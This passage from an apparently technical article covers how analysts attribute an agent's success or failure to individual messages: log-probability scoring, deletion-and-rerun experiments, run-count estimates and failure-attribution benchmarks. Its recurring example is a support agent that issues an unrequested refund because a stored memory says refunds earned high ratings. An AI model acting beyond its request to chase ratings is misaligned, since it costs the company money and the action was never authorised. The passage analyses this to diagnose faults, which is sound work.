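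*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggests that the misleading values arise because the formula includes sets of features that an explanation shouldn't count. In the road-sign example, the direction and distance are on the same sign, so a driver would normally see both or neither. If we treat the sign as a single player, it gets all 5 points at the second junction, and we don't have to split them between the arrow and the mileage. Beechey and colleagues mention grouping features to reduce computation and make the results easier to read. In this example, grouping also removes combinations that would never occur.

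Even correct shares are easy to over-interpret. The 2023 paper includes a taxi game in which the agent loses 10 points for trying to pick up a passenger in the wrong place. The paper reported that the taxi's $y$ coordinate contributed more to the return than its $x$ coordinate, because an agent that knows only $x$ is more likely to attempt a pick-up in the wrong place. The 2025 paper reports that the two coordinates had accidentally been swapped. In the corrected results for the same position, $x$ contributes more than $y$, so the 2023 paper had given a plausible explanation for a wrong result.

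Beechey and colleagues therefore recommend testing any explanation inferred from the shares. In Minesweeper, unopened squares that hid mines had negative shares of the return, possibly because seeing an unopened square makes the agent more likely to open it. They checked this by computing each square's share in the probability that the agent opens that square, and found that the shares of the unopened squares were positive.

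## Language-model agents: removing a message and running the task again

A language-model agent works in a loop. The model reads a history of text, then writes reasoning and a command, such as a web search, a file edit or a refund. Software runs the command and adds the result to the history. The observations are messages (user requests, tool results, web pages, stored notes). Each one normally stays in the history, where it can affect every later decision. The return is often 1 for success and 0 for failure, in which case the expected return is the success rate.

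### Why the agent took one action

Suppose a customer asks about a delayed parcel, and the agent issues a refund that nobody requested. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, look for the message behind such an action. They show the model the recorded history one message at a time and compute, after each message, the probability $p$ that the model would now write the action $a$ that it eventually took. The score of message $m_i$ is

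$$g_i = \ln p(a\mid m_1,\dots,m_i) - \ln p(a\mid m_1,\dots,m_{i-1}).$$

In the refund example, the decisive message was a stored memory that earlier refunds had earned high ratings. The method also scores each sentence in the highest-scoring messages by how much the action's log-probability falls when the sentence is removed and by how well the sentence supports the action on its own.

The message scores add up to the total change in log-probability, but they depend on the order of the messages. If two notes both recommend refunds, the first gets most of the credit, even if either would have been enough.

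Qian and colleagues tested the method on eight runs of agents that used Llama-3.1-70B. Five people marked the sentences they thought most likely to have contributed to the action, and the researchers kept only the sentences all five had marked. The method's top-ranked sentence was one of these in 94% of cases, compared with 81% for a method that only deletes sentences. These percentages measure agreement with human readers, who were also inferring the cause from the text.

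The method never runs the environment, so, like a saliency map, it explains the action and not the return. Because it uses a logarithm, it also gives the same score to raising an action's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand as to raising it from one in a thousand to certainty, although only the second change could noticeably affect the success rate.

### Text has no small changes

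There is no slightly different version of a word, so instead of a finite difference the analyst has to delete or replace a message and run the task again. If $h$ is the history and $J(h)$ the expected return when the agent continues from it, the effect of message $m$ is

$$J(h) - J(h \text{ without } m).$$

The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) defines intervention-based attribution with essentially this formula. The formula does not divide by a step size, so it avoids the bias caused by too large a step. However, the result applies only to the specific deletion or replacement tested.

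The pathwise estimator is useless here. A model represents each *token* (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers called an *embedding*. A tiny change in an embedding almost never changes a token the agent writes, so the derivative of success is zero in almost every run, as it was for the coffee shop's gauge that only triggered orders.

The score function still works if the analyst has the model's weights, because the probability of each token the agent writes is differentiable in the embeddings of the message. But the message stays in the agent's context, so every token the agent writes afterwards adds a term to the score. An agent that writes 300 tokens on each of 30 turns adds 9,000 terms. If each term has a standard deviation of 0.1 when the analyst moves the message's embeddings towards those of a neutral text, the sum has a standard deviation of about 9.5. With a success rate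 of one half and a return baseline of 0.5, the estimate from one run has a standard deviation of about 4.7, so reaching a standard error of 0.05 takes about 9,000 runs.

The same 9,000 runs can be used for every message. But they give only a derivative, and the embeddings right next to the real ones don't correspond to any text. Integrating towards the neutral text would mean repeating the calculation at several points. Differentiating through a long history also takes a lot of memory. When Qian and colleagues tried a gradient method, they ran out of memory on their longer cases, even though they were explaining only one action.

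Reweighting recorded runs, which worked for an agent without memory, fails here for the same reason that the score function becomes noisy. The weight of each run would be a product of 9,000 probability ratios. If the logarithm of each ratio has a standard deviation of 0.1, a few runs would have nearly all the weight.

### About 11,900 runs for 30 messages

Suppose an agent's history contains 30 messages at a moment that the analyst can restore, and the agent succeeds 60% of the time from there. Removing an important message lowers this to 50%. The analyst wants an 80% chance of detecting the drop and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no drop. Each version of the history then needs

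$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.6\times 0.4 + 0.5\times 0.5)}{(0.6-0.5)^2} \approx 385$$

runs. There are 31 versions, the full history and 30 shortened ones, so testing every message takes about 11,900 runs. If a run takes ten minutes and costs €0.50, that is 83 days of running time, which many machines can share, and about €6,000.

This may still be too few. If none of the 30 messages mattered, the tests would produce one or two false alarms on average. Keeping the risk of any false alarm at 5% raises the total to about 24,000 runs. Detecting a drop of two percentage points instead of ten takes about 9,500 runs per version. The analyst can reuse the runs with the full history only if all the comparisons start from the same moment. Removing each message as it arrives requires separate comparison runs for each one, because the chance of success changes as the task goes on.

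Removing a random half of the messages in each run requires far fewer runs, because every run provides evidence about every message. In 770 runs, each message is present about 385 times and absent the rest. The drawback, as with shifting all the pixels of an Atari screen at once, is that the analyst learns a message's average effect when half of the others are missing, which can differ greatly from its effect in the full history.

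Common random numbers offer little help. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) notes that they are hard to apply once two runs have different histories. Shah also notes that models hosted by a provider can give different answers to the same input even at temperature zero, where the most likely token is always picked. Jin and Gao's joint draws would require access to the token probabilities. Even if the probabilities under the two histories overlapped by 99.9% at every token, two runs of 9,000 tokens would match throughout only about once in 8,000 attempts.

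A single rerun is weak evidence. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) reports that pass rates on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points from one run to the next. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) found that restarting failed web tasks fixed 6.9% of them, more than methods that first had a model criticise the failure. Restarting also turned some successes into failures. An analyst who removes a message from a failed run and then sees one success therefore can't conclude that the message caused the failure.

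### What a deletion measures

Comparing recorded runs of an agent can greatly exaggerate the effect of a message. *The Cost of Failure* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect of leaving failed commands and their error messages in the history. An agent using the model Qwen3-8B in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, succeeded in 40.1% of runs without errors, but in only 6.7% of runs where errors made up at least 40% of the text. Harder tasks cause more errors and more failures, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the error messages.

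Wang and colleagues isolated the effect of having a failed turn in the history by restoring the same state with the same number of remaining actions and inserting failed turns that left the state unchanged. One such turn lowered the success rate by 4.3 to 4.7 percentage points. Neutral text of the same length also lowered it, by 0.9 to 2.3 points. Across all their settings, the error content accounted for 1.9 to 3.8 points, and the rest of the drop came from the longer history.

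Deleting one existing failed turn raised the success rate by 2.0 to 2.5 points, and deleting two raised it by 13.6 to 20.0 points. These results don't show that the second deletion was worth far more than the first, because the researchers measured the two effects on different sets of histories and because deletion shortens a history as well as removing content. They repeated some of the experiments three times with very similar results, but always on the same tasks, so the narrow confidence intervals don't show how much the effect would vary on other tasks.

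The timing of a deletion can matter even more than its content. Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting*, ran two coding agents on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and deleted parts of their histories. They deleted the text either two turns after it appeared or immediately, before the agent could read any tool results it contained. The table shows how many tasks each agent solved:

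| Deleted text | Mini-SWE-agent, after two turns | Mini-SWE-agent, immediately | Trae agent, after two turns | Trae agent, immediately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.6 | 72.6 | 74.6 | 74.6 |
| All reasoning | 74 | 75 | 72 | 77 |
| All tool results | 69 | 14 | 70 | 0 |
| Both | 59 | 2 | 43 | 0 |

Two turns after receiving a tool result, an agent has already acted on it and may have written down the important part. Deleting the result then measures only the value of keeping it in context. $J(d)$ describes the effect of having seen a message, so to measure it the analyst has to remove the message before the agent reads it.

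Agents can also recover deleted information. When Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues deleted random tool results, the agents usually looked up the deleted files again 1.5 to 5 times as often as the files they still had. With all tool results deleted after two turns, Trae agent still solved 70 tasks, but its median run was 73% longer and 29 runs reached the limit of 200 turns. For an agent that can look up deleted text again, the correct attribution depends on the return. The text appears nearly worthless if the return counts only success, but clearly valuable if the return also penalizes each turn.

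Whatever the analyst leaves in place of deleted text can itself change the agent's behavior, as a grey square on an Atari screen can. When the researchers deleted random tokens instead of whole results, Trae agent sometimes treated the fragments as damaged files and tried to repair them. With half of the tool output deleted immediately, 67 of its 100 runs got stuck repeating the same command, compared with 8 when the researchers removed whole results and left a note.

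Some messages matter only because of what the agent does next. Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026), in *Bridge Evidence*, give the example of a question about the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. One passage names the governor, Linda Lingle, but not her party. The agent needs the name for its next search, which finds the party. Someone who judged the passage only by whether it answers the question would call it useless.

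Mukhopadhyay and colleagues deleted each document that a search agent had read, one at a time, and reran the search from that point. They made 23,322 deletions across a sample of 1,000 questions. The median deletion did not change the answer, the quality of the next search or the number of turns. They combined these three measures into one score and compared it with how much each document helped a model that read only that document. The correlation was −0.03, so a document's usefulness in isolation barely predicted its effect on the agent.

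Individual scores in this study are less reliable than the overall pattern. The researchers used temperature zero to limit noise, but they did not report reruns with nothing deleted, which would have shown how much of the variation was due to chance. On average, the answers were very slightly better without the deleted document.

The analyst must also decide whether to let other people in the conversation react to the change. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) describes a method that changes one of a model's earlier replies and then replays the recorded user messages. Keeping the user messages fixed makes the comparison simpler, but it leaves out any effect the new reply might have had by changing what the user said next.

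### Finding the faulty step by reading

Much of the research on agents' failures is about which step went wrong instead of which message mattered. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the *decisive error* as the earliest mistake whose correction would turn the failure into a success. This definition concerns what would happen in a rerun, but to create their dataset, Who&When, they had three experts read the records of 184 failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents.

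The reading took about 84 hours. The experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled disagreements by discussion. When the researchers asked language models to find the errors, the best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in only 14.2%. The models were from 2025, but a higher score from a newer model would still only show closer agreement with the experts' labels.

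A method may score well without reading the record. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time on the labelled data they examined. They then replayed the database changes from 596 failed runs of customer-service agents, checking each run for a step after which the correct actions could no longer produce the desired result. Only 66 of the runs (11%) had such a step. In most of the others, the agent had stopped too early. On the failures whose decisive step the replay could confirm, naming the last step did little better than chance.

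### Finding the faulty step by rerunning

*AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaced expert labels with reruns. Another model, which sees the correct answer, proposes a better action for each step of a failed run, starting with the first. The system takes that action and continues, and the researchers label the first step where this leads to success as the cause of the failure. They also inserted errors into successful runs, so they knew where the fault was. Together, the two methods produced more than 2,000 labelled failures. A small model trained on them outperformed much larger models on Who&When by up to 18 percentage points.

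The procedure, as described, reruns each step once, so a lucky success can end the search too early. Suppose the true mistake is at step 15 and any rerun has a 10% chance of succeeding by luck. The search would wrongly identify one of the first 14 steps as the mistake 77% of the time. Readers can't detect this problem from the Who&When score, because it again measures agreement with human labels.

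*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tests how well 13 models diagnose 62 failed runs by agents that handle refunds, recalls and stock in a simulated online shop. Each model names a step and a replacement action. The program restores the shop to its state just before that step, takes the new action, and lets the original agent continue five times. Since a rerun can succeed by chance, the program also repeats the original action and continues five times as a placebo. The score is the success rate with the new action minus the success rate with the original action.

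The placebo, which restarted the run at a random step with the original action, led to success 27.7% of the time, even though Canale and Soulis had selected runs that rarely recovered by themselves when restarted early on. The best model's corrections raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo. No difference between any two models was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, and the researchers estimate that detecting a ten-point difference between two models would take about 84 failures.

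In one failed run, the agent sent the customer an incomplete email at step 43. Seven models wrote an email that led to success in all five continuations, compared with one in five for the placebo. Another model changed the refund one step earlier, and none of its five continuations succeeded, although three of the five placebo runs from that step did. A reader might have found both diagnoses plausible. Canale and Soulis also ranked the models by how often they chose the same step as most other models, but this ranking correlated at only 0.43 with the ranking from reruns.

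Five continuations per failure are enough to estimate an average over 62 failures but not to explain a single failure, because the difference between two sets of five runs can have a standard error of up to 32 percentage points.

Rerunning also makes it hard to separate a step's effect from the effects of later steps. Shah's method has the agent decide again at one step and then continue, so the agent also makes every later decision again. A harmless early step can then seem to matter because the real mistake comes after it. Shah therefore blames the latest step whose effect is still statistically distinguishable from zero. With more runs, the analyst can detect smaller effects, so the blame may move to a later step. Shah tested the method only on artificial examples with known causes.

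Other methods combine reruns with judgement. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces steps and reruns everything after them to find repairs that make a failed run succeed. *DoVer* (2025) tests explanations of a failure by changing the run accordingly, but relies on a language model to judge part of the result.

These studies mostly change the agent's actions, but attributing the return to an observation requires changing what the agent read. Shah's software can replace a tool's result or edit the history, and *AgentCheck* (2026) alters tool results before they reach the agent. Canale and Soulis came close to such a test by accident, because many of their corrections made the agent read a document or an order that it had skipped. These corrections raised the success rate by 41 points on average, compared with 46 for corrections that redid the faulty operation.

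### Refunds, emails and live websites

All these reruns need an environment that can return to an earlier state. A coding agent's files are easy to copy, and before changing anything, Canale and Soulis check that their simulated shop exactly reproduces every recorded observation. But nobody can unsend an email to a real customer, and a live website may have changed by the second run. For this reason, Shah's demonstrations use imitations of real tools. *DoVer* reports that adding restore points to existing agent software took considerable engineering work.

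Replaying recorded tool outputs works only while the agent issues the same commands as in the original run. If it searches for something new, there is no recorded output. The analyst can have another model generate one, but then the attribution also depends on how well that model imitates the real tool.

If the important decision is irreversible, the analyst can stop just before it and ask the agent to choose many times without carrying out the choice. Suppose the support agent issues an unjustified refund in 80% of trials with the stored memory in its history and in 10% without it, and each such refund costs €60. The memory then costs the company €42 on average, with a standard error of about €3 for 100 trials of each version. This calculation is the sum over actions from the section on randomised agents, with a known cost in place of an estimated $Q$ value. It attributes the return to the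 message, rather than only explaining the action, if the analyst knows what each choice is worth and nothing else that follows depends on the message.

If the analyst can't restore the environment or assign a value to the decision, they can still run a randomised trial on new tasks. The software removes a certain kind of message, such as stored notes about past ratings, from a random half of future tasks, and the analyst compares the success rates. Assigning tasks at random as they arrive means that changes in a live website affect both halves equally. Detecting a difference between success rates of 60% and 50% takes about 770 tasks. The trial estimates the average effect of that kind of message, but it can't show what one message contributed to one past failure.
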